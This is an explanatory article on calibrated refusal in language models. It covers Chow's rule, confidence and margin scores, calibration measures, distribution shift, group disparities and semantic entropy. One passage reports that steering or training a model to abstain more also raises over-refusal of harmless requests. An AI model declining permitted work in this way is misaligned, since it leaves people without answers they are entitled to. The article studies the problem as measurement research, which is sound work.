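# Calibrated refusal in language models using confidence and margin signals

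## Declining to answer and how it is measured

Calibrated refusal is a method for deciding when a language model should withhold an answer. For each question, the developer estimates a quantity, usually the probability that the model's answer would be correct, and the system answers only if the estimate is above a chosen threshold. "Calibrated" means that answers given an 80% probability of being correct should be correct about 80% of the time. The method comes from classification, an older branch of machine learning that has a well-developed theory of when a program should make no prediction.

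A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" and "not spam". It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and predicts the label with the highest probability. One version of the margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities. A small margin means that the input is near a decision boundary, where the top two labels are equally probable. The designer may prefer that the classifier make no prediction for such an input, because the prediction would be close to a random guess between the two labels.

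A language model has no such list to choose from. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes it as a network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. In the book's example, the text is "so long and thanks for", and the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If it drew "all", then "the" now has a probability of 0.77. The system produces answers to questions in the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then gives "Darwin" a high probability once "Charles" has been added. Each of these probabilities is for the next token, and none is the probability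 that the finished answer is true.

### Reasons for declining

A model may decline to answer because it lacks the knowledge, because the question has no answer or leaves out something the answer depends on, or because the request is harmful. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, classifies these reasons under model knowledge, the query and human values, respectively. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each. The example for missing knowledge is a question about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. The example for a defective query is a question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out, without saying which film of that name is meant. The harmful request is for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. These categories can overlap. Nobody could name the author of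 an invented novel, so the first example could also count as a question without an answer.

Declining means withholding an answer for any reason. Abstention is declining because the answer would probably be wrong or because nobody could know it. Policy refusal is declining because the request is harmful or not permitted, and declining a harmless request on those grounds is over-refusal. The literature uses these terms less strictly. Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for all three grounds, while Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, use "refusal" for both missing knowledge and harm. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals in public training data into "cannot" and "should not" families, which is close to the split between abstention and policy refusal. The "should not" family also includes refusals unrelated to harm,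 such as when an application's developer has told the model to avoid a subject.

Questions that have no answer or omit necessary information need separate handling. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test collection for such questions, gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much Prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. Better knowledge of pharmacology would not help. The collection also covers false premises, matters of opinion, events after the model's training, questions whose answer nobody knows, and requests whose intent is unclear. Confidence is hard to use as a guide for these questions. A model could attach high confidence to "50 mg", which is the right dose for a 10 kg dog, even though the owner gave no weight. Where no correct answer exists, it is hard to say what a probability of being correct would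 refer to. A threshold has a clearer use when the reason to decline is the model's missing knowledge or potential harm, and the discussion from here on covers those two reasons.

Declining for lack of knowledge depends on the probability that the answer is correct, while declining for harm depends on the probability that answering leads to harm. These estimates can support opposite decisions. A model may well get the lock-picking tutorial right, but a correct tutorial is more useful to a burglar than a flawed one. A question about a forgotten poet's birthplace is likely to draw a wrong answer but unlikely to hurt anyone. Wen and colleagues therefore define three separate functions, each running from 0 to 1: one for whether the query is answerable, one for the model's confidence in a particular answer, and one for agreement with human values. The confidence function needs an answer to score,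 but the values function can also score the request alone. If any function is zero, the system declines outright. The designer chooses how to combine intermediate values.

Deciding whether to refuse takes more than a good estimate of the probability of harm. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith list that probability alongside the severity of the harm, the number of people affected and whether the information is freely available. A 1% chance of mass casualties matters more than a 50% chance of mild embarrassment, so the probability at which a model refuses should be lower for more severe harms. They also reject the idea that an unhelpful response is automatically safe.

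OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks a model's possible responses from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. (OpenAI has since revised the text; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits among the August 2026 changes.) Because no answer ranks above a wrong one, a model can do better by abstaining than by risking a mistake. But the ranking doesn't specify how much worse a mistake is than abstaining, and how sure a model should be before it answers depends on that difference.

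The two grounds for declining, missing knowledge and harm, are less separate inside the network than their definitions suggest. Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one prompt beyond the model's knowledge, one harmful prompt, and a near-identical counterpart to each that deserves an ordinary answer. They recorded the network's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and for each ground subtracted the average for the answerable prompts from the average for the prompts to decline. This gave one direction for missing knowledge and one for harm. In six models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar (1 would mean identical directions). A simple classifier trained to tell harmful prompts from their harmless counterparts also told unknown from known with 80 to 86% accuracy, but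 one trained to tell unknown from known told harmful from harmless with only 58 to 63% accuracy.

Itai and colleagues added such directions to the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and found that the direction for one ground for declining also changed how often the model declined on the others. A developer who trains a model to abstain more may therefore also get more over-refusal, and should measure both abstention and over-refusal. It is harder to say how strong the effect is in borderline cases, because Son and colleagues kept only the clear cases, the sets on which all six models declined and answered as intended.

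### Confidence, ranking and calibration

Suppose a system has answered ten factual questions and assigned a confidence to each answer. Confidence is any score meant to rise with the probability that the answer is correct, even if the score is not itself a probability.

| Question | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | correct |
| 2 | 0.98 | correct |
| 3 | 0.97 | correct |
| 4 | 0.96 | correct |
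| 5 | 0.95 | correct |
| 6 | 0.91 | correct |
| 7 | 0.88 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.86 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.84 | wrong |
| 10 | 0.82 | wrong |

The system declines to answer when its confidence is below a set threshold. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) describes such a system as a predictor that produces answers and a gate that releases or withholds them. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. At a threshold of 0.85, the system answers questions 1 to 8 and gets two wrong, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2/8, or 25%. At 0.90, it answers six questions, all correctly, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is zero.

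Neither coverage nor selective risk means much alone. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a system that always abstains has zero coverage and an undefined selective risk, because it gives no answers. Researchers therefore often vary the threshold across its whole range and plot selective risk against coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls this plot the risk-coverage curve and describes the area under it as a popular summary, with smaller areas being better. For the ten answers, selective risk stays at zero up to 60% coverage, then rises through 14%, 25% and 33% to 40%, the error rate when the system answers everything.

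The shape of that curve depends only on the order of the scores. So does AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5. The six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and the correct answer scores higher in all of them, so AUROC is 1. If questions 6 and 7 swapped confidences, one pair would be reversed and AUROC would be 23/24, about 0.96.

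These scores are poorly calibrated, though. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so more than 80% of answers with confidences in the eighties should be correct, but all four of them are wrong. A developer who trusted the scores and wanted every answer to be at least 80% likely to be correct would set the threshold at 0.80 and show all ten answers, including the four wrong ones.

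The usual measure of this failure is expected calibration error, or ECE. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sets out the recipe: sort the answers into bins of equal width by confidence, take the gap between the share correct and the average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. With $n$ answers, and $B_m$ for the answers in bin $m$,

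$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

With bins 0.1 wide, the answers in the table fall into two bins. The upper bin holds six answers, all correct, with an average confidence of 0.96, a gap of 0.04. The lower bin holds four answers, all wrong, with an average confidence of 0.85, a gap of 0.85. ECE is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.85, or about 0.36. With all ten answers in a single bin, ECE falls to 0.32, because underconfidence on the correct answers cancels part of the overconfidence on the wrong ones. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) identifies this dependence on the number of bins as the problem with all measures of this kind.

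The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower score is better. The ten answers score 0.29, and nearly all of that comes from the four confident mistakes.

A system that gives the same ten answers but attaches a confidence of 0.60 to every one has an ECE of exactly zero, because six of the ten are correct. Its Brier score is 0.24, better than that of the system in the table. But its AUROC is 0.5, and its confidence scores are useless for deciding what to withhold, since any threshold lets through all ten answers or none. Terven and colleagues warn that the Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell outcomes apart, so a better score does not by itself show better calibration.

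Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor ranking. Moving scores above 0.90 towards 1 and scores below it towards 0 would fix the calibration in the table without changing the order of the answers. The lazy system gives every answer 0.60, so no such adjustment can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For some purposes, a developer with enough answers already marked right or wrong can do without calibrated probabilities and look up which threshold gives an acceptable error rate. Ten answers would not be enough, and the threshold of 0.90 looks flawless partly because it was chosen using the same ten. Calibration matters more when the developer sets the threshold by weighing the consequences of answering wrongly against those of declining, or when people read the scores themselves.

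Even then, a low ECE is weak assurance, because ECE averages over the whole confidence scale, while a deployed system answers or declines at a single threshold. For this reason, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses a more direct test. It sets a target for selective risk, tunes the threshold to meet it, and measures how far the risk on the test questions is from the target, averaged over a range of targets.

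In principle, the same measures work for policy refusal, with "harmful" replacing "correct" as the outcome. Harm is harder to label, however. Trivia questions come with reference answers, but someone has to judge which requests were harmful, and reasonable judges will disagree about some of them, such as a request for a lock-picking tutorial.

These calculations all assume that a score exists. A classifier provides one because it assigns probabilities to the labels it chooses among, but a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Can a confidence or margin score computed from free text still rank answers well enough, and come close enough to a true probability, to be used to decide when a model should abstain? Can a similar score be used to decide when a model should refuse a request as harmful?

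## How a classifier abstains near its decision boundary

A classifier should abstain when predicting has a higher expected loss than abstaining. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied this idea to machines that read printed characters, where worn type and noise in the device can make one letter look like another. The designer assigns a loss to each outcome, and the machine takes the decision with the lowest expected loss. Chow returned to the problem in 1970, and researchers now call the solution Chow's rule.

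### Chow's rule

Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, use the simplest set of costs: a correct prediction costs nothing, an error costs 1, and abstaining costs $c$. Suppose that label $y$ has probability $p(y \mid x)$ for the input $x$. A classifier that predicts $y$ is wrong with probability $1 - p(y \mid x)$, so this is also the expected cost of the prediction. The cheapest prediction is the most probable label. Abstaining costs $c$ whatever the true label is, so the classifier should abstain when

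$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid x) > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \max_y p(y \mid x) < 1 - c.$$

If the two sides are equal, both choices cost the same.

If an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of $c = 0.2$, the threshold is $1 - c = 0.8$. When the top label has a probability of 0.7, predicting it has an expected loss of 0.3, so the classifier abstains. At 0.9, the expected loss is only 0.1, so the classifier predicts the label. Above the threshold, the exact probability doesn't affect the decision. Charoenphakdee and colleagues use this by training one classifier per label to determine only whether that label's probability exceeds $1 - c$, which avoids estimating the probability itself.

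With two labels, the rule makes the classifier abstain in a band around the decision boundary, $p = 0.5$, where $p$ is the probability of the positive label. When the penalty for abstaining is $c = 0.2$, the classifier predicts "positive" if $p$ is above 0.8, predicts "negative" if $p$ is below 0.2, and abstains in between. Suppose the input is a single measurement $x$ and $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The boundary is at $x = 0$, and $p$ reaches 0.8 at $x = \ln 4$, so the classifier abstains between about −1.39 and 1.39. Halving $c$ to 0.1 widens the band to about ±2.20. At $c = 0.5$ the band disappears, because the more probable of two labels always has a probability of at least 0.5.

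Designers often can't state $c$, because it is hard to say, for example, how many unnecessary referrals to a specialist are as bad as one missed diagnosis. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways of posing the problem. The designer can set a penalty for abstaining, fix the highest acceptable selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise selective risk. (Chow's 1957 paper had already considered minimising the error rate at a given rejection rate.) Franc and colleagues proved that the same kind of strategy is optimal for all three. The classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss and answers if that loss is below a threshold. It may choose at random whether to answer when the loss is exactly on the threshold. The result also holds when some errors are worse than others, such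 as missing a tumour compared with raising a false alarm. In that case the classifier needs the expected loss, not just the largest probability, to decide whether to answer.

The error threshold for an individual input can be looser than the target for the whole set. Suppose 100 inputs each have a 1% chance of error and another 50 each have a 12% chance. Answering all 150 produces seven expected errors, a selective risk of 4.7%, so a classifier with a 5% target can answer the riskier 50 too.

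All these solutions, like the risk-coverage curve, depend on how a score ranks the inputs. The area under that curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverage levels. For the ten answers scored earlier, it is about 0.11. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is chosen at random.

Those ten answers were already in the best possible order, with every error at the end, so AURC cannot reach zero unless the classifier makes no errors. Comparing scores therefore requires using the same classifier for each. A normalised version of AURC corrects for the classifier's error rate by assigning 0 to the best possible order and 1 to a random order.

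### Scores for distance and confidence

Chow's rule needs the true probabilities, which nobody knows, so practical systems rank inputs by a score that the classifier can compute. The most literal measure of nearness to a boundary comes from the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two labels with a flat surface. It computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ a learned constant, and predicts according to the sign. The distance from $x$ to the surface is

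$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

With $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, the point $(3, 4)$ is 4 units from the boundary and the point $(1, 1)$ is 0.4 units away. The classifier would abstain on $(1, 1)$ first.

A neural network's last layer works in much the same way. Earlier layers turn the input into a list of features, $h$, and the last layer computes a logit $z_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j$ for each label. The usual confidence score is the largest softmax probability, the top label's probability after the conversion from logits. With the logits sorted from highest to lowest, it is

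$$\frac{e^{z_1}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)} + e^{-(z_1 - z_3)} + \cdots}.$$

The second form shows that this score depends on the top label's lead over every other label, whereas the logit gap, $z_1 - z_2$, uses only its lead over the second-highest label.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) proposes two margin scores, the logit gap, which it traces to a 1989 system for reading handwritten digits, and the geometric margin. The geometric margin divides each logit by the length of its weight vector, $d_j = z_j / \lVert w_j \rVert$, and takes the difference between the two largest results. Each $d_j$ is the signed distance from the features to the surface where that label's logit is zero. The division can change which label ranks first. For example, logits of 6 and 5 with weight vectors of length 3 and 2 become distances of 2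 and 2.5. The distance to the boundary between the top two labels is $(z_1 - z_2)/\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert$, which neither score exactly equals.

With two labels, the largest probability and the logit gap rank inputs identically, because a probability of 0.8 always corresponds to a gap of $\ln 4$. With three or more labels, the two rankings can differ.

### When confidence and margin disagree

Suppose a classifier with six labels assigns these probabilities to two inputs:

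| Input | Top label | Second label | Other four together | Probability gap | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 1.41 |

Suppose a classifier's top two labels are nearly tied for input A, while input B has a clear leading label. If the probabilities are right, the classifier's prediction is correct 50% of the time for A and 45% of the time for B. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0.52 for an abstention, the classifier should answer A and abstain on B under Chow's rule, for a total expected loss of 0.50 + 0.52 = 1.02. A margin threshold that accepts only one of the two inputs would accept B, raising the total to 0.55 + 0.52 = 1.07.

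The conflict can also occur at higher confidence. A top label at 0.85 with a single rival at 0.15 has a smaller margin, on either measure, than a top label at 0.82 with five rivals at 0.036 each. At $c = 0.17$ the threshold is 0.83, so the classifier should answer only in the first case.

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) explains when each score gives the best ranking by treating abstention as a statistical test of whether a prediction is right or wrong. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs at $x$ among the classifier's correct predictions, and $p_w(x)$ the density among its wrong ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$. Among all rules that withhold the same share of correct predictions, this one lets through the fewest wrong ones. Any score that always rises with the ratio produces the same ranking, so it works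 just as well.

The largest probability passes this test under one condition. If $q(x)$ is the true chance that the prediction for $x$ is correct, and $\pi$ is the classifier's overall accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{q(x)}{1 - q(x)} = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}.$$

For example, at 80% accuracy the last factor is 4. If a kind of input is three times as common among correct predictions as among wrong ones, the odds that a prediction on it is correct are 12 to 1, a 92% chance. Since $q$ rises with the likelihood ratio, the largest probability is an optimal score whenever it equals $q(x)$ for each input. A low calibration error does not guarantee that it does. The system that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.60 had a calibration error of zero, but 0.60 was not the chance of being correct for any particular question. The largest probability can also differ from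 $q(x)$ and still be an optimal score, as long as it puts the inputs in the same order.

The logit gap needs a further condition. Write $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the two largest probabilities and $L$ for the total probability of all the other labels. Heng and Soh show that

$$e^{z_1 - z_2} = \frac{d_1}{d_2} = \frac{d_1}{1 - d_1}\left(1 + \frac{L}{d_2}\right).$$

The first factor on the right is the odds of being correct, which an optimal score should track. The bracket distorts those odds. With two labels, $L$ is zero and the gap is optimal. With more labels, it is approximately optimal as long as $L$ is much smaller than $d_2$. The bracket is 1.02 for input A but 5 for B, because B's four trailing labels together have four times the probability of the runner-up. This is why B has a large margin despite its worse odds.

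The gap has one compensating advantage: its ranking of inputs doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. If every logit doubles, every gap doubles and the inputs stay in the same order. The ranking by largest probability can change. Doubling the logits has the effect of squaring each probability and rescaling the results to sum to one, which raises the largest probability from 0.50 to 0.51 for input A and from 0.45 to 0.77 for input B. B now ranks first, although the predicted labels are the same. Liang and colleagues prove that as the scale grows, the ranking by largest probability approaches the ranking by logit gap.

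A network's original logits may be badly scaled, and a common way to repair calibration is to multiply them all by a constant. Doing so doesn't change how the logit gap ranks inputs, so an error in scale doesn't affect that ranking. The ranking can still be wrong, as it is for A and B if the original probabilities were right. Choosing between the two scores therefore takes experiments.

### Margins under distribution shift

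A deployed classifier receives inputs that differ from its training data. Liang and colleagues distinguish errors on ordinary inputs, on inputs that look different but have a known label (such as blurred photographs), and on inputs whose true label is not among the classifier's labels. They wanted one score that could detect all three kinds of error without access to the training data.

The researchers first used an artificial problem with four clusters of points, one per label, at the corners of a square. The horizontal and vertical axes are the decision boundaries. When the classifier abstained on 20% of the points, using the geometric margin removed points along the axes. Using the largest probability removed points near the centre, where all four labels have similar probabilities, but kept some points that lay on a boundary further out. When the researchers moved every point by up to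 0.5 in each direction, the margin still gave a lower selective risk than the largest probability. When they moved the points by up to 2, which mixed the clusters together, the margin no longer gave a lower risk at high coverage.

The margin outperforms softmax confidence in this problem partly because of how the logits were scaled. For clusters of this shape, softmax returns the true probabilities when the logits are multiplied by about 6.7. The comparison used multipliers from 0.1 to 4, so every softmax score in it was underconfident.

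The main test used EVA, an image classifier with 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. It applied 19 kinds of corruption to the 50,000 test images and included 17,256 photographs of things that none of the labels cover. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average selective risk in percent over all coverage levels. The second is the average over coverage levels up to 10%, where the classifier answers only its highest-scoring inputs. The last column is for a score based on the distance to the nearest training examples.

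| Test images | Logit gap | Largest probability | Neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.39 / 0.16 | 3.38 / 3.20 | 4.58 / 0.99 |
| Ordinary and corrupted | 4.77 / 0.24 | 5.93 / 4.52 | 6.78 / 1.22 |
| Ordinary and unknown labels | 11.7 / 1.04 | 12.6 / 13.1 | 10.8 / 1.18 |
| All three kinds | 5.43 / 0.34 | 6.56 / 5.21 | 7.16 / 1.24 |

The geometric margin did about as well as the logit gap. Both outperformed the largest probability in every row, and their lead was by far the widest at low coverage, which matters to a designer who can tolerate many abstentions but few errors. When unknown labels were included, the predictions with the largest probabilities were wrong 13% of the time, compared with 1% for those with the largest gaps.

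The advantage did not extend to the other two main tasks. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the average selective risk with shifted images included was 10.0% for the logit gap and 10.1% for the largest probability. On Amazon reviews, where the classifier assigns one of five sentiment labels to a text, the figures were 14.2% and 14.0%.

Heng and Soh later found the same split. They tested CLIP, a model that matches images to written labels, on ImageNet and on mixtures of ImageNet with sketches, artistic renditions, corrupted images and other variants. Selective risk averaged 8.4% with the largest probability and 5.7% with the logit gap. On Amazon reviews, the largest probability again did slightly better, at 13.9% against 14.1%. They used the softmax at its default scale and did not address calibration, so rescaling might have reduced the difference on images.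 The choice between confidence and margin made almost no difference on the review task, which is the closest of these to language modelling.

### Where a large margin is misleading

An input can have a large margin, meaning that it is far from the decision boundary, because it is far from all the training examples. The last layer is linear, so if an unusual input produces features ten times as large, the gaps between its logits also grow about tenfold. With two labels, increasing the gap from 1 to 10 raises the top label's probability from 0.73 to 0.99995.

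A classifier is also always wrong when it lacks the correct label, as when one with labels only for cats and dogs is shown a horse. Liang and colleagues expected that no logit would be clearly the largest for such inputs, and their low-coverage results mostly support this. But a horse could resemble a dog much more than a cat, and then the margin would be large.

One option is to measure an input's distance to the training data directly. This measure, neighbour distance, had the lowest average selective risk in the test with unknown labels, 10.8%. But on ordinary images its average selective risk was nearly twice that of the logit gap, because an input can resemble the training data and still be hard to classify. Liang and colleagues make the same point about detectors for unfamiliar inputs. Even a perfect detector would accept every familiar input that the classifier gets wrong, and a real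 one also rejects correct predictions on familiar inputs that it wrongly flags as unfamiliar.

Heng and Soh changed what the distance measures. The developer first runs the classifier on labelled examples and separates those it got right from those it got wrong. The score for a new input is then the difference between its distance to the wrong group and its distance to the right group, so it is high for an input that resembles past successes more than past failures. In one version it is

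$$s(x) = \log v_k(x) - \log u_k(x),$$

where $u_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest correctly classified example and $v_k$ the distance to the $k$-th nearest misclassified one. Given enough examples, this score also rises with the likelihood ratio, and it requires no calibration.

On the CLIP tests, the change reduced the average selective risk of neighbour distance from 9.8% to 5.9%, close to the logit gap's 5.7%. Adding the new score to the logit gap reduced the risk to 5.0%. On ordinary ImageNet images, the combination still beat the gap alone when the developer had only 1% of the labelled examples, but its advantage was negligible at 0.1%.

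A simpler distance did not help in a recent image experiment. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels, and scored its 10,000 test predictions, 708 of which were wrong. The AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions was 0.923 for the largest probability and also for entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread over the labels. It was 0.822 for the distance to the average features of the predicted label, and 0.881 for a combination of all three scores. Among the 5,000 most trusted predictions, 8 were wrong when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by the combination.

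The experiment used one training run. Despite its name, it included no shifted images, so it doesn't test the case distance scores are meant for. It also left out the comparison with misclassified examples, which improved the distance scores in Heng and Soh's work. In their CLIP tests, too, the plain distance scores did worse than the largest probability.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each label. For example, if a network overstates its confidence mainly when it predicts "cat", a stricter threshold for that label can compensate.

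The errors can also depend on something other than the predicted label. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) describes a disc cut by two straight lines. Both labels are equally likely everywhere on one side of the first line, while on the other side the second line separates them perfectly. The right policy is to abstain on the whole random side, however far a point is from the second line. A linear classifier that has learned the second line and abstains in a band around it would withhold good predictions on the separable side and guess at random outside the band on the random side. Chow's rule would abstain correctly if given the true label probabilities, but these can't be inferred from the distance to the classifier's boundary.

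Mao and colleagues therefore train a second function, a rejector, to decide when to abstain. It can be added after the classifier has been trained. In their experiments on three image datasets, this two-stage method consistently did better than treating abstention as one more label. But a trained component isn't always better than a simple score. In tests by Liang and colleagues, a network with a built-in selection component matched the logit gap on CIFAR-10 but did worse than both the gap and the largest probability on ImageNet.

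### Unequal effects across groups

Abstention can raise average accuracy while leaving some people worse off. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five image and text datasets in which a classifier can learn a misleading shortcut. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients with fluid and no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated.

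The researchers divided each collection into groups by true label and shortcut, such as patients with fluid but no device, and gradually raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy rose on all five collections. On MultiNLI, the classifier decides how two sentences are logically related, and negation words are the shortcut. When average coverage was lowered from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more, because its more confident predictions in that group were more likely to be wrong.

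A signed margin explains how this can happen. For two labels, Jones and colleagues take half the logit gap and give it a plus sign if the prediction is correct and a minus sign if it is wrong. Calling this quantity $M$, a threshold $\tau$ removes everything between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, which leaves an accuracy of

$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(M \ge \tau)}{P(M \ge \tau) + P(M \le -\tau)}.$$

Suppose $M$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred at 1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increases accuracy from 84% to 96%. For a group whose curve is centred at −0.5, the same change lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%, because the threshold removes a larger share of the group's correct predictions than of its errors. Jones and colleagues proved that for bell curves, and for a wider family of symmetric distributions, abstention increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50%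 and lowers it if accuracy starts below 50%.

A group that starts above 50% can still fall behind. For comparison, the researchers constructed a hypothetical classifier that keeps the same number of right and wrong predictions at each threshold but picks them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this on their worst groups. A risk-coverage curve for the whole population would not show this problem, so a developer has to draw one for each group.

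As a remedy, they trained the classifiers to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, before setting any abstention threshold. This made accuracy more equal across groups. Abstention then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets, at nearly the same rate as in the hypothetical comparison. The method requires a group label for each training example, which developers often don't have.

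## What takes the place of labels when the output is free text

Chow's rule assumes a fixed list of labels, exactly one of which is correct. A language model chooses among strings of text, and many strings can give the same answer. Before applying the rule, a developer has to turn the strings into a small set of competing options. Developers commonly group the strings by meaning, ask the model whether one proposed answer is true, or add "I don't know" to the possible answers, and the margin is a different quantity under each method.

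### Why the rule fails on strings

Suppose a model gives these probabilities to five answers when someone asks for the capital of France:

| String | Probability | Meaning | Total for the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.30 | Paris | 0.70 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.25 | Paris | |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 0.15 | Paris | |
| "Lyon" | 0.20 | Lyon | 0.30 |
| "It's Lyon" | 0.10 | Lyon | |

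The two most probable strings are only 0.05 apart, but both mean Paris, and the gap between the two meanings is 0.40. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0.35 for abstaining, Chow's threshold is 0.65. Paris passes it with a total probability of 0.70, while a system that scored each string separately would have a top probability of 0.30 and abstain.

Entropy shows the same contrast. For options with probabilities $p_i$, it is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero when one option has all the probability and $\ln n$ when $n$ options are equally likely. The five strings have an entropy of 1.54, close to the maximum of 1.61, while the two meanings have an entropy of 0.61. The remaining 0.93 is uncertainty about wording, which is irrelevant to whether the model should answer.

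In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) tested the gap in probability between the two most probable strings as a confidence score on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. The score's AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance. When they read the answers, they found that the gap was often about as large between two paraphrases as between two answers that disagreed. They also suspected that the gap discards too much information, since probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 have the same gap as 0.06 and 0.01.

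Ignoring paraphrases can change which answer ranks first. Suppose a model gives Paris a total probability of 0.65 and Lyon 0.35. If it splits Paris across three wordings, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, but always words Lyon the same way, the most probable string is "Lyon".

A separate problem is that a string's probability shrinks as the string grows, because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a twelve-token sentence 0.28, even when both state the same fact. A common remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives both answers the same score. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this assumes long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. That assumption is sometimes false, and the averaged scores no longer add up to one across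 the possible answers.

A likely answer can still be false, even after a developer has accounted for wording and length. The 0.70 in the table is the probability that the model will answer Paris. It equals the probability that Paris is correct only if the model is calibrated over meanings. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting a date only if the model knew it. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

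### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues proposed computing the entropy over meanings, which they call semantic entropy. Nobody can list every string a model might produce, so the method works from a sample. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this procedure:

1. Ask the model the question ten times, drawing tokens at random so that the answers can differ. Ask once more with a setting that strongly favours the most probable tokens, and treat the result as the answer to be judged.
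2. Put the first of the ten answers in a cluster of its own.
3. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster. A second model judges whether each of the two answers entails the other, meaning that if one is true the other must be true as well. If entailment holds in both directions, the answer joins that cluster. If it matches no cluster, it starts a new one.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
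5. Compute the entropy of the rescaled totals.

In symbols, with $c$ for a meaning cluster, $s$ for a string and $x$ for the question,

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x).$$

The judge sees the question along with the two answers, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only when read as a reply to the question.

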